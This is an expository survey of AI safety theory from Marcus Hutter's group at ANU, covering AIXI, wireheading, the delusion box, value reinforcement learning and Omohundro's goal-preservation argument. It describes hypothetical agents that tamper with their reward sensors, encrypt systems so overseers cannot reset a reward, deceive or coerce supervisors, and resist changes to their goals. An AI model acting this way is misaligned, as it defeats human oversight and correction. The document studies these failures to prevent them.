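# AI safety research in Marcus Hutter's group at the Australian National University

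## The Canberra group and the ideal agent it studied

From about 2014, researchers around Marcus Hutter at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra studied how a highly intelligent machine could go wrong. Most of their work concerned AIXI, a mathematical description of an agent that learns to act well in almost any environment. No one can build AIXI because it needs unlimited computing power, but its definition fits on one line, so researchers can prove theorems about what it would do. The Canberra researchers asked whether such an agent would take over its own reward signal, rewrite its goals, resist shutdown or destroy itself by exploring.

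Hutter earned a doctorate in physics in Munich. According to his website, *HomePage of Marcus Hutter*, he has worked on the foundations of learning and reasoning since 2000, first at the Swiss AI institute IDSIA and then at ANU. He calls the resulting theory universal artificial intelligence, and AIXI is its central agent. When his students took up the theory, human-level AI was only just becoming respectable. Jan Leike (2016) wrote in his Canberra doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, that serious researchers had avoided the subject for decades and crackpots had filled the gap.

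### The theses

Only one of the group's doctoral theses, Tom Everitt's *Towards Safe Artificial General Intelligence*, is entirely about safety. The speaker biography for a London seminar by Everitt (2022) calls it the "first PhD thesis fully focused on AGI safety". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a machine that can learn the full range of tasks that humans can. The thesis dates from May 2018, the same month as *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018), which surveyed the young field's problems and proposed solutions.

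Leike's thesis supplies the theory of exploration, which covers how an agent should try unfamiliar actions when some mistakes are permanent. It uses the setting of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Many of its basic definitions come from Hutter and from Tor Lattimore's *Theory of general reinforcement learning*, an earlier Canberra doctoral thesis. Elliot Catt's *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2022) has one chapter on safe exploration, and most of the others cover the theory's foundations, such as the measurement of simplicity and the choice of actions and rewards. John Aslanides's master's thesis, *AIXIJS* (2016), turned the theory into small simulations that run in a web browser. Hutter and Leike supervised it, with Leike joining from Oxford over Skype.

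Much of the group's other safety work appeared in papers written with master's and honours students. The fellow students Leike thanks include Jarryd Martin, Aslanides and Daniel Filan. Filan wrote an honours thesis under Hutter and Leike.

| Author | Thesis | Degree | Date | Main question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattimore | *Theory of general reinforcement learning* | Doctorate | 2013 | When can an agent learn to act well if it knows almost nothing about its environment? |
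| Aslanides | *AIXIJS* | Master's | October 2016 | How do AIXI and its relatives behave in small simulated worlds? |
| Leike | *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* | Doctorate | November 2016 | How should an agent explore, and in what sense can it be optimal? |
| Everitt | *Towards Safe Artificial General Intelligence* | Doctorate | May 2018 | What could make a very intelligent agent unsafe, and what could prevent it? |
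| Catt | *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* | Doctorate | April 2022 | Can universal AI guide the construction of general AI, and can its agents explore safely? |

The dates for Aslanides, Leike and Catt come from their title pages. Lattimore's comes from Leike's citation, and Everitt's from the bibliography of *REALab* (2020), a paper on agents that tamper with their feedback. Researchers are still developing the theory. The computer science bibliography dblp lists a 2025 paper by Cole Wyeth and Hutter on universal agents that are part of their own environment, and another by Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Jessica Taylor.

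### Actions, percepts and value

The theory begins with an agent and an environment that take turns. At step $t$ the agent chooses an action $a_t$. The environment then returns a percept $e_t = (o_t, r_t)$, made up of an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$, and step $t+1$ begins. In Leike's example of a robot, the actions are the movements of its motors and the data it sends over a network, and the observations come from cameras and other sensors. The reward might come from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal.

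The record of everything before step $t$ is the history:

$$h_{<t} = a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 \dots a_{t-1} e_{t-1}$$

A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every possible history. It may name a single action or assign a probability to each. An environment, written $\nu$, gives the probability $\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t} a_t)$ of each percept $e_t$ after history $h_{<t}$ and action $a_t$. The letter $\mu$ stands for the true environment, which the agent does not know.

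The agents in the Canberra theory may see only part of the world and have to remember the rest. Much of the literature on reinforcement learning instead assumes that the latest observation contains all the agent needs for its decision, as a chess position does. The theory also drops the usual assumption that an agent can recover from any mistake. A robot that drives off a cliff, for example, may learn nothing more. Researchers use the word "trap" for a situation in which no later action can recover the lost value.

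The agent aims to collect as much reward as possible over its whole future. Since an endless sum of rewards can be infinite, each reward is multiplied by a discount $\gamma_k$, a non-negative number that depends on the step $k$. The discounts must have a finite sum. In the most common scheme, geometric discounting, $\gamma_k = \gamma^k$ for some fixed $\gamma$ below 1. The discount determines how far ahead the agent has reason to plan. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the next 459 steps carry 99% of the remaining weight, however old the agent is. Under other schemes, the agent becomes more far-sighted with age. If $\gamma_k = 1/k^2$, for instance, covering 99% of the remaining weight takes roughly 99 times as many steps as the agent has already taken.

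The value of a policy is the discounted reward that it can expect:

$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\, \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\!\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma_k r_k \;\middle|\; h_{<t}\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}$ is the probability-weighted average over all futures that can follow history $h_{<t}$ when policy $\pi$ acts in environment $\nu$, and $\Gamma_t$ is the sum of the discounts from step $t$ onwards. Leike assumes that every reward lies between 0 and 1, so dividing by $\Gamma_t$ keeps the value in the same range.

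If the agent knew $\mu$, it would only have to compute the policy with the highest value in $\mu$. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, calls this informed agent AIμ and considers it unremarkable. The hard part is acting well without knowing $\mu$.

### From two candidate environments to all of them

An agent that does not know its environment can consider many candidates at once. It gives each candidate $\nu$ a weight $w_\nu$, which expresses how strongly it believes that $\nu$ is the true one. The weights it holds before it has seen anything are its prior. To predict the next percept, the agent averages the candidates' predictions according to their weights. This average is the Bayesian mixture, written $\xi$:

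$$\xi(e_t \mid h_{<t} a_t) = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu \, \nu(e_t \mid h_{<t} a_t)$$

After each percept the agent corrects the weights by Bayes' rule:

$$w_\nu \leftarrow w_\nu \, \frac{\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t} a_t)}{\xi(e_t \mid h_{<t} a_t)}$$

A candidate gains weight if it gave the percept a higher probability than the mixture did, and loses weight if it gave a lower one.

AIXI's prior favours simple environments. Aslanides, in *AIXIjs*, the website for the browser simulations, writes it as

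$$w_\nu = 2^{-K(\nu)}$$

where $K(\nu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of $\nu$: the length in bits of the shortest computer program that reproduces the environment's behaviour. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with a program ten bits shorter than another's starts with 1,024 times the weight. The rule is a numerical form of Occam's razor, the maxim that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits.

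For example, suppose an agent can press a red button or a blue one, and each press gives a reward of either 1 or 0. The agent considers two environments, $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$, whose shortest programs are one bit and two bits long, respectively. The simplicity prior assigns them weights of 1/2 and 1/4, which the agent rescales to 2/3 and 1/3 so that they add up to 1.

| | Chance that red pays | Chance that blue pays | Weight at the start | Weight after red pays 0 |
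|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment $\nu_1$ | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Environment $\nu_2$ | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

At the start, the mixture predicts an average reward of 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.2 = 0.6 for red and 2/3 × 0.4 + 1/3 × 0.6 ≈ 0.47 for blue, so the agent presses red. It receives 0. This result had a probability of 0.4 under the mixture, compared with 0.2 under $\nu_1$ and 0.8 under $\nu_2$. The weight of $\nu_1$ therefore falls to 2/3 × 0.2/0.4 = 1/3, and that of $\nu_2$ rises to 2/3. The mixture now predicts an average reward of 0.4 for red and about 0.53 for blue, so the agent presses blue.

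This agent looked only one press ahead. An agent that plans for two presses, and counts both rewards equally, also considers what it will learn from the first press. Red is still the better first press, with an expected total of about 1.25 against 1.07 for blue. The first press contributes 0.6 of that 1.25 and the second about 0.65, which is more because the agent will have seen the first result and can switch buttons if red fails. Such an agent therefore explores only when it expects to gain more reward from the information than it gives up to get it.

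AIXI applies the same procedure to every environment that a computer could simulate. Researchers usually write its choice of action in terms of programs:

$$a_t^{\text{AIXI}} = \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{e_t} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \; \sum_{k=t}^{m} \gamma_k r_k \sum_{q \,:\, U(q,\, a_{1:k}) = e_{1:k}*} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. $U$ is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Each program $q$ is a candidate environment, which takes actions as input and outputs percepts. The last sum runs over all programs that, given the actions $a_1$ to $a_k$, produce output beginning with the percepts $e_1$ to $e_k$; the asterisk means that anything may follow. Each such program contributes $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits. This sum measures how probable those percepts are, and it multiplies the discounted reward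 $\gamma_k r_k$.

The alternating $\max$ and $\sum$ signs describe planning. The agent assumes that it will take the best action at each step, and averages over the percepts the environment might return. The planning runs from the present step $t$ to a last step $m$, which can grow without limit, and $\arg\max$ picks the first action of the best plan. The actions and percepts before step $t$ are the ones that actually occurred. AIXI learns from this history because programs that contradict it drop out of the last sum. Hutter's original version arranged the sums a little differently. Leike proved that the older arrangement does not correctly maximise expected reward, and called the repair "only a minor technical correction".

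AIXI will eventually learn to predict the consequences of its actions if the true environment is among its candidates. Leike considers this a weak requirement, because nothing in current physics suggests that the universe does anything a computer could not simulate. But AIXI itself is not computable, so a world that contains a second AIXI is not among the candidates.

### Two assumptions behind the safety problems

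The first assumption is that the agent is separate from its world. Leike calls this the dualistic model, in which the agent influences the environment only through its actions and the environment influences the agent only through percepts. Hutter pictured two computers joined by a pair of tapes, one for actions and one for percepts. Each computer also has a private work tape that the other cannot reach, so no event in the environment can erase the agent's memory, slow its calculations or replace its policy. This is accurate enough for a program that plays chess or Go. But a robot's processor is a physical object in the robot's environment, and a person or the robot itself can damage or alter it. Leike acknowledged that real agents are part of the environment that computes them, and that the theory of how such agents should make decisions was underdeveloped. The model's separation of agent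 and environment raises questions about shutdown and self-modification, because both involve changes to the agent that the tapes cannot carry.

The second assumption is that the agent's only goal is reward. Hutter included reward in the model so that humans could control the agent. He wrote that humans would be part of the agent's environment and that "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong". But the formula contains only the number $r_k$ and nothing about how that number arose, so a supervisor's honest praise and a forged signal of the same size count equally. Leike set the matter aside: "Where this reward signal originates does not concern us here." AIXI will do what its designers intend only as long as doing so also earns it the most reward.

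An agent that cares only about the reward signal has a motive to interfere with it, and may be able to even if the first assumption holds. In the model, the source of the reward is part of the environment, so the agent's actions can affect it. If the supervisor is a person, the agent can try to deceive or coerce that person without touching its own hardware.

One can change the second assumption and keep the rest. Aslanides describes utility agents, which learn and plan as AIXI does but replace the reward with a utility function $u$. This function scores histories or states of the world, whether or not a reward signal reflects them. AIXI is the special case in which $u$ equals the reward. Knowledge-seeking agents are another case. Their utility function measures how much they learn, and they ignore rewards.

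### Why study an agent that no one can build

With unlimited computing power, a machine could play perfect chess by working through every possible game. Hutter pointed out that it still couldn't drive a car or survive in the wild, because nobody has defined those tasks precisely enough for a machine to search for the answer. He offered AIXI as a mathematical definition of the problem that AI research is trying to solve.

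AIXI matters to safety research because it represents the limit of increasing intelligence. Some failures of a learning system come from ignorance or poor planning, and a more capable system will make them less often. But if AIXI would fail in the same way, for reasons unrelated to ignorance, greater capability won't fix the problem, and designers have to change the goal or the set-up. Other failures appear only in capable agents. Leike observed that the learning algorithms of 2016 usually could not access their own internal workings and were not smart enough to understand their own architecture. They therefore could not subvert their reward mechanisms, so experiments on them would have shown little sign of the problem.

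Whether AIXI is literally a limit depends on how well ordinary computers can approximate it. Hutter constructed a computable version, AIXI*tl*, which considers only programs of at most $l$ bits that run for at most $t$ steps. Its computing time grows as $t \cdot 2^l$, which for programs of 100 bits is about $10^{30}$ times $t$. Leike noted that AIXI*tl* does not converge to AIXI even as the bounds grow, and proved that no algorithm can converge to AIXI's exact choices. But the same thesis also shows that for any margin of error, however small, there is an algorithm whose successive guesses settle on a policy within that margin of AIXI's value. Ordinary computers could therefore achieve nearly optimal behaviour in principle, but the computation would take too long to be practical.

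Hutter called AIXI the most intelligent unbiased agent possible, a claim that Leike's results on badly chosen priors later undercut. Members of the group also disagreed about what the theory is for. Catt argued that better and better approximations of AIXI would eventually lead to practical general AI. Leike thought AIXI describes what strong AIs would have in common, ignoring the details of their learning algorithms, and does not prescribe how to build one. Neural networks already easily outperformed the approximations of AIXI in 2016. They have since become the main route to general-purpose AI, and Catt's own thesis uses large language models to give agents a common set of actions. Leike's reading is more modest and fits this history better. It also limits what a theorem about AIXI can establish about a trained network, which may not plan ahead or pursue reward as AIXI does.

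## Wireheading: agents that subvert their own reward signal

An agent wireheads when it subverts the reward or evidence it receives instead of doing the task its designers intended. The word goes back to a 1954 experiment by Olds and Milner, in which rats pushed a bar to send current through a wire into the reward centre of their brains. Hibbard (2012) recalls in *Model-based Utility Functions* that the rats neglected eating to do so. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of a chess program that receives a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A moderately intelligent program tries to win, but a sufficiently intelligent one alters its sensors so that they always report 1.

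Self-modification is a different problem, in which an agent changes its own policy or utility function. The chess program that alters its sensors changes neither and still maximises reward, as its designers built it to do.

Wireheading differs from a badly chosen reward, where the signal is accurate but measures the wrong thing. In *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, Everitt and Hutter (2018) cite an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which learned that it could score more by circling and hitting the same targets than by finishing the race. A better scoring rule would have fixed this, but no scoring rule helps against an agent that can write its own score. Everitt and Hutter describe a hypothetical program that maintains a computer system and discovers a variable in memory that tracks its reward. The program raises the variable far beyond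 its normal range, then encrypts the system so that nobody can lower it again. They also count replacing the function that calculates the reward as wireheading, for instance when an agent writes its own software update.

### The delusion box

In 2011 Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, gave the problem a mathematical form. They placed a device, the delusion box, between the environment and the agent's senses. Each action now has two parts, $a_t = (d_t, a^e_t)$. The environment receives $a^e_t$ as usual and produces an observation $o^e_t$. The other part, $d_t$, is a small program that the box runs on this observation before the agent sees it:

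$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$$

At first the box passes everything through unchanged. An agent that learns how the box works can make itself see anything. The box stands for any shortcut a real machine might use to control its own inputs, such as reprogramming the hardware that issues its reward.

Ring and Orseau compared four agents. All of them learn and plan as AIXI does, but they have different utility functions and weigh the future differently.

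| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward contained in its observations | Sets the reward to 1 permanently |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching, as early as possible, a goal defined by its observations | Produces the shortest series of observations that counts as success |
| Prediction-seeking | The number of observations it predicts correctly | Produces a series that is easy to predict |
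| Knowledge-seeking | The number of possible environments it can rule out by some distant time, weighted by their prior probability | Avoids constant use of it |

The argument about the reinforcement-learning agent compares two values. Let $P$ be the probability, in the agent's estimate, that the box exists, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward it expects if the box exists but it does not use it. Using the box is worth at least $P$, since the reward is then 1 whenever the box is real. Leaving it alone is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, even if the agent would earn the full reward of 1 in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, once

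$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

The threshold is 2/3 if honest work brings an average reward of 0.5, and about 0.91 if it brings 0.9. Success at the intended task delays wireheading but does not prevent it, because the threshold stays below 1 as long as honest work earns less than the maximum. AIXI is a special case of this agent, so the argument applies to it too. But Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored enough to reach the required confidence in the box. They call their results "statements" supported by "arguments", not theorems.

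The goal-seeking agent uses the box at a much lower $P$, because its utility halves with every step of delay. If it needs ten steps to reach its goal honestly and three to fake the observations, it will use the box once $P$ exceeds $2^{3-10}$, or 1/128. The prediction-seeking agent uses the box to block out the real environment, which might surprise it. Both agents stop observing the real environment, whereas the reinforcement-learning agent has to falsify only its reward and can still observe everything else.

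Ring and Orseau also considered environments that can overwrite the agent's program. In their simplest case, the only alternative program is a "simpleton" that makes the delusion box output zero. The original agent can give itself a reward of 1 at every step, so it receives full reward for exactly as long as its program stays intact. Its best behaviour is then identical to that of an agent whose only goal is to survive. A machine that has taken control of its reward would therefore still have a reason to act on the world. Ring and Orseau suggest that the goal-seeking agent might first secure a safe place to use the box by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating.

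The knowledge-seeking agent has no reason to use the box because it cannot learn anything about the world from observations that it writes itself. Ring and Orseau concluded that such an agent may be best suited to general AI. Leike notes that an agent that seeks unpredictable observations will be distracted by noise, such as a screen of static, which remains unpredictable but teaches the agent nothing. A later version by Orseau and colleagues avoids this by valuing only observations that help to distinguish one possible environment from another. A more basic limitation is that knowledge-seeking is, as Hibbard points out, a very specialised goal, and most people who build an agent want it to do something else.

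### Scoring a model of the world

The three agents that use the box all calculate their utility from what they observe. Hibbard proposed to calculate it from what the agent believes about the world. The agent first learns a model $q$ of its environment from its history $h$ of actions and observations. It then scores the states that the model describes, many of which it can't observe directly:

$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z)$$

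Here $z$ is one possible sequence of hidden states in the model, $P(z \mid h, q)$ is its probability given the agent's history, and $u_q(h,z)$ is its score. Hibbard gives the example of his dogs, which he cannot see or hear but believes are resting in the kitchen. He cares about their welfare in this mental picture, and covering his eyes would not improve it.

He worked through a small case in which an environment has three hidden switches that follow a fixed pattern, except that one of them goes the wrong way 1% of the time. The agent normally sees two of the switches, and its utility is 1 whenever it correctly names the position of the third. It also has a delusion box, which lets it overwrite what it sees. Once the agent has learned the pattern, it can work out the third switch from the other two. It doesn't use the delusion box, because overwriting its observations would make it miss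 the occasional errors in the pattern and guess less accurately.

The agent avoids the box here because it needs accurate information to earn utility. Hibbard acknowledges that this reason disappears in a fully predictable world, where an agent with a perfect model gains nothing from further observation. He also acknowledges that he has shown the result for examples and has not proved it for a broad class of agents. (He did prove, under some assumptions, that such agents would not choose to change their own utility functions.)

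The score is hard to define because the designers must write it before the agent has learned its model, so they do not know what the model will contain. For chess, this problem does not arise because they can supply the model themselves. If they know nothing about the environment, Hibbard considers the task impossible. The physical world falls between these extremes, since the designers can supply a description and the agent can look for the part of its model that fits. Hibbard's example is a utility of 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise, which requires the agent to find John Smith and his health in a model it built itself. Hibbard assumes that suitable matching algorithms exist. He notes that a description may fit nothing in the model, in which case the agent fails or has to keep learning.

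Everitt and Hutter regard the difficulty of specifying the utility function as the main drawback of agents with a fixed one. A goal such as making humans happy is hard to define, and harder to define in terms of the internal states of a neural network, which its designers cannot easily read. The scheme also relies on the agent's model being right. Hibbard replied in a later note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), that an agent with a bad model will have simpler and more serious accidents first, just as a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer can come to harm without a delusion box.

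### Learning what to value

If designers can't write the utility function down, the agent might learn it. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed an agent that is uncertain which utility function is correct and treats its experience as evidence. For each action $a_t$, it considers every complete future history $h$ and calculates

$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid h_{<t}a_t) \sum_{u} P(u \mid h)\, u(h)$$

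The first probability is the chance of that future, and the second is the chance that $u$ is the correct utility function, given everything the agent would have seen by then. A forum essay, *Value learners & wireheading*, illustrates this with a drone that has to deliver a sandwich to a customer who may be at home or at work. The drone starts with equal belief in two utility functions, one for each destination, and can ask where the customer is for a small penalty. If it judged plans by its present mixture of the two, both destinations would be equally good and it would have no reason to ask. Dewey's agent judges a plan by the beliefs it will hold afterwards, so it counts the benefit of asking.

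This removes the simplest kind of wireheading. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems for agents that are part of their world, observes that a reinforcement learner works against each barrier that designers put in its way. An agent that applies a utility function to possible futures leaves nothing for such barriers to protect. But if it judges plans by its future beliefs, it has an incentive to arrange for evidence in favour of a utility function that is easy to satisfy. The forum essay suggests testing for this by asking whether the agent would expect to gain from pressing a magic button that rewrote human brains. *Embedded Agency* similarly describes an agent that drugs people to make its job easier. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) worked out when some types of agent have this incentive.

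An agent's incentive to wirehead depends on whether the two probabilities in Dewey's formula are consistent with each other. If both come from a single set of Bayesian beliefs, the agent cannot expect to move its beliefs in a chosen direction, and evidence it is certain to receive does not change them. But if a separate rule turns evidence into values, the agent may know that a piece of evidence is fake while the rule treats it as genuine. Everitt and Hutter based their 2016 proposal on this mismatch.

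### Value reinforcement learning

Everitt and Hutter wanted to keep the convenience of controlling an agent through reward but remove the incentive to wirehead. In their scheme, value reinforcement learning, the agent treats the reward as evidence about a utility function it does not know. The agent acts once and receives one reward.

1. The agent takes an action $a$, which leads to a state $s$ of the world.
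2. A supervisor with the true utility function $u^*$ looks at the state and issues an inner reward $\check r = u^*(s)$. In chess, this could be a referee who declares the result.
3. The inner reward passes through a delusion function $d_s$, which represents the condition of the agent's sensors in state $s$. The agent receives only the observed reward $r = d_s(\check r)$.

If the sensors are accurate, $d_s$ leaves the reward unchanged, so $r = \check r$. If they always report 1, $r$ is 1 no matter what the referee declared.

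The agent has two sets of beliefs. The distribution $B$ concerns what will happen: $B(s \mid a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads to state $s$, and $B(r \mid s)$ is the probability of observing reward $r$ in that state. The distribution $C$ concerns what is valuable. It begins with a prior $C(u)$ over possible utility functions. From this prior one can calculate how probable each reward would be if it reported the state's true utility:

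$$C(r \mid s) = \sum_{u \,:\, u(s) = r} C(u)$$

After observing $r$ in state $s$, the agent discards every utility function that gives $s$ a value other than $r$ and rescales the probabilities of the rest to get $C(u \mid s, r)$. This rule treats the observed reward as genuine, even when $B$ contains the information that the sensors are broken.

The agent values an action by the utility it expects under these updated beliefs:

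$$V(a) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid a) \sum_{r} B(r \mid s) \sum_{u} u(s)\, C(u \mid s, r)$$

On its own, this does not prevent wireheading. Every utility function that remains after the update gives $s$ the score $r$, so the average of $u(s)$ over those functions is also $r$. The formula therefore reduces to expected reward, and the agent wireheads just as an ordinary reinforcement learner does.

Everitt and Hutter therefore limit the actions that the agent may take. An action is consistency-preserving if, for every state that it might lead to and every reward,

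$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s)$$

In words, the reward the agent expects to see must have the same distribution as an accurate reward would. Suppose the chess agent doesn't know which positions are good and gives each of the rewards −1, 0 and 1 a probability of 1/3 under $C$. If it fixes its sensors at 1, then $B$ gives that reward a probability of 1. The two distributions differ, so the agent is not allowed to fix its sensors. The designers only have to compare two probabilities, without listing the ways of tampering with a sensor or detecting tampering in the agent's internal states.

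The proof that this removes the incentive takes two steps. For a permitted action, one can replace $B(r \mid s)$ with $C(r \mid s)$ and apply Bayes' rule. Here $C(r \mid s, u)$ is 1 if $u(s) = r$ and 0 otherwise:

$$\sum_r C(u \mid s, r)\, B(r \mid s) = \sum_r C(u \mid s, r)\, C(r \mid s) = C(u)\sum_r C(r \mid s, u) = C(u)$$

The agent's expected belief in each utility function after receiving the reward therefore equals its belief beforehand. Everitt and Hutter adapted this requirement from Armstrong's principle of conservation of expected ethics. They compare it to looking for milk in a fridge, where seeing milk should change one's beliefs but deciding to look should not. In their comparison, a self-deluding agent looks into the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of its eyes.

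Substituting the result into the value formula gives

$$V(a) = \sum_{s,u} B(s \mid a)\, C(u)\, u(s)$$

The value of a permitted action no longer depends on the reward $r$. It depends only on the states the action brings about, which the agent evaluates using its present beliefs about utility, so the agent gains nothing by changing the signal. The agent can still learn, because the reward it actually receives will usually shift those beliefs in one direction or the other.

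### A worked example and a small experiment

Everitt and Hutter illustrate the difference with two possible outcomes of a chess game, a neutral position and a loss. The agent considers two utility functions. It gives a prior of 2/3 to the true one, $u_1$, which penalises losing, and 1/3 to $u_2$, which rewards losing.

| | Prior | Score of the neutral position | Score of a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
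| $u_1$ (true) | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| $u_2$ | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

The agent can choose either outcome and set its sensors to any value. Without the constraint, if it loses on purpose and fixes its sensors at 1, it will observe a reward of 1 after a loss. Only $u_2$ gives a loss that score, so the agent's belief in $u_2$ rises from 1/3 to 1. Under $u_2$, the loss is worth 1. The neutral position is worth 0 under both utility functions, so the agent prefers to lose and deceive itself.

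The constrained agent may not do this. Under $C$, a reward of 1 after a loss has a probability of only 1/3, but with the sensors fixed it is certain. If the agent loses with honest sensors, the value is

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times(-1) + \tfrac{1}{3}\times 1 = -\tfrac{1}{3}$$

The neutral position is still worth 0, so the constrained agent chooses it.

The constraint still permits some delusions. In the neutral position, both utility functions predict a reward of 0, so sensors can be stuck at 0 or swap 1 and −1 without violating the constraint. The paper says that both delusions are also permitted after a loss, but this conflicts with the paper's own definition, because $C$ then assigns probability 0 to a reward of 0, and the swap reverses the probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. The error does not affect the theorem.

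Everitt and Hutter also ran a toy experiment. Each of its 20 states combined one of five inner states with one of four sensor modes: honest, inverted, stuck at the worst reward or stuck at the best. The experiment had seven possible rewards, from −3 to 3, and ten possible utility functions, and the agents could move to any state. An ordinary reinforcement learner always picked a state with sensors stuck at 3. The constrained agent chose only among consistency-preserving actions, which under most settings of the experiment led only to states with honest sensors.

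The experiment confirms that the algebra works in a program, but it is a weak test of the idea because the agents knew exactly where each action would lead. The designers also gave the constrained agent two states in which they knew the sensors were accurate, and the agent derived its prior over utility functions from those states.

### The premises of the proof

The theorem covers only a single action and a single reward, and Everitt and Hutter list the extension to many steps as future work. The extension matters because an agent that acts repeatedly has reason to care what it will later believe. If designers built an agent to maximise the final formula directly and updated $C(u)$ after every reward, its goal would change at each step, and it would have a reason to prevent its own future learning. The constrained agent is meant to avoid this by evaluating actions according to its future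 beliefs from the start.

In their 2018 report, Everitt and Hutter extended the idea to long sequences of actions. A policy passes their "corruption test" if the agent expects its belief in each candidate reward function to stay the same on average. If the agent chooses only among policies that pass, it gains nothing from corrupting the data as such. But they warn that sometimes no policy will pass, which can happen when one part of the system can perfectly predict what another part is about to learn. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020), Armstrong, Leike and colleagues found further problems for agents that learn a reward function while pursuing it. Such an agent may refuse to learn, or choose an action that is worse than another under every reward function it considers possible.

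The second premise is that $B$ and $C$ agree whenever the sensors report reward accurately. Without it, the test would forbid legitimate actions. For example, a chess agent's $B$ might correctly predict a reward of 1 for checkmate while its $C$ still leaves open whether checkmate is good. The test would then treat winning as tampering. Everitt and Hutter say that how to construct suitable distributions is an open question, and they sketch two approaches.

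One approach derives the prior $C(u)$ from $B$. The designers find a few states in which the sensors are certain to be accurate, perhaps by running the agent under supervision, and solve for the prior that reproduces the rewards $B$ predicts there. Each such state gives one equation for each possible reward. With ten utility functions and seven rewards, at least two states are necessary, and two well-chosen ones were enough in the experiment. It is unclear how this would work with an unlimited range of utility functions, or when no prior fits exactly. The other approach derives $B$ from $C$, but it requires the designers to specify how the sensors behave in every state. If they could do that, they could tell the agent to maximise the inner reward directly and would not need the constraint.

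Even with suitable distributions, the test is strict because it requires exact equality in every state with nonzero probability. An agent like AIXI, which assigns some probability to every computable possibility, might have no action that passes. Everitt and Hutter assume that at least one does, and ask whether equality on average would be enough.

Another condition concerns the utility functions the agent considers. One of them might assign high utility to the observed reward itself. An agent that believed in this function would tamper with its sensors because it valued the tampered state, and no evidence could refute the function, because it agrees with every reward the agent ever sees. An appendix to the 2016 paper acknowledges this problem and shows that it disappears if every candidate function ignores the condition of the sensors. It applies the same point to Hibbard's argument, noting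 that a utility function over states of the world protects against wireheading only if it doesn't value the delusion. The appendix suggests restricting the candidates to functions that score every small part of the world by the same rule and add up the results, so that the sensors would count for very little. It also suggests that the dangerous functions may start with too little weight to matter.

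The last premise is that the agent's sensors misreport the reward only if the agent deliberately tampers with them. The theorem shows that the constrained agent has no motive to do so. Everitt and Hutter need the premise to conclude that the observed reward remains the real one and that the agent will therefore learn the true utility function. They call this assumption "very natural" because practitioners already take it for granted, but they concede that the agent might delude itself by accident and that somebody else might interfere with its sensors.

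They expect accidents to be rare for two reasons. Tampering usually takes effort that the agent could spend on something useful, and a distorted signal can never carry more information than the original, so they expect the agent to prefer the original. The theorem does not support the second reason. Information has no value in the final formula for $V(a)$, because an agent that acts only once cannot use what it learns. The constrained agent is indifferent to the state of its sensors, and will damage them if the best way to reach a good state involves doing so and the damage passes the consistency test. Rewards can also be wrong without any tampering. The 2018 report gives the example of a self-driving car that appears to be at its destination because of a bug in its satellite receiver. The group's later work on corrupt reward drops the assumption that only the agent can corrupt the signal.

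Everitt and Hutter expected their construction to extend to agents that learn from something other than a numerical reward. In inverse reinforcement learning, an agent infers what people want by watching what they do. In apprenticeship learning, it can also ask them for advice. Both fit the same equations if $r$ stands for a person's action or recommendation. They also have the same weakness, because an agent that controls its own senses can choose what it sees people do.

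## Self-modification: would an agent change its own goals?

A chess program that fixes its sensors at 1 still has the goal its designers gave it. If the program can also edit its own code, it can replace that goal with one that it satisfies whatever happens on the board. Designers can't easily deny a capable agent the means to modify itself. A humanoid robot could plug itself into a computer terminal and patch its code, and a Mars rover could damage its own computer by driving into a rock. It would be safer if the agent had no reason to make a harmful change.

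### Omohundro's argument for goal preservation

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost every sufficiently advanced AI would protect its goals, whatever its design. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, called this tendency a drive, by which he meant a tendency that is present unless designers explicitly counteract it. The paper appeared in conference proceedings in 2008. Its argument for goal preservation rests on four premises:

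1. An intelligent system has a goal and takes the actions that it expects to achieve that goal best.
2. Some of its possible actions change its own software or hardware, and such a change affects everything it does afterwards.
3. The system can foresee the effects of such a change. In particular, it can foresee that its future self will act on whatever goal it then has.
4. The system judges the change by the goal it has now, as it judges any other action.

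Changing its goal therefore usually looks like a bad move to an agent. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference presentation, Omohundro gives the example of an agent that loves books. If an arsonist changed the agent's goal to burning books, the agent would work against its old goal. Agents would resist smaller changes too. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro argues that a robot built to win chess games would resist an attempt to make it also value checkers, because it would then play less chess.

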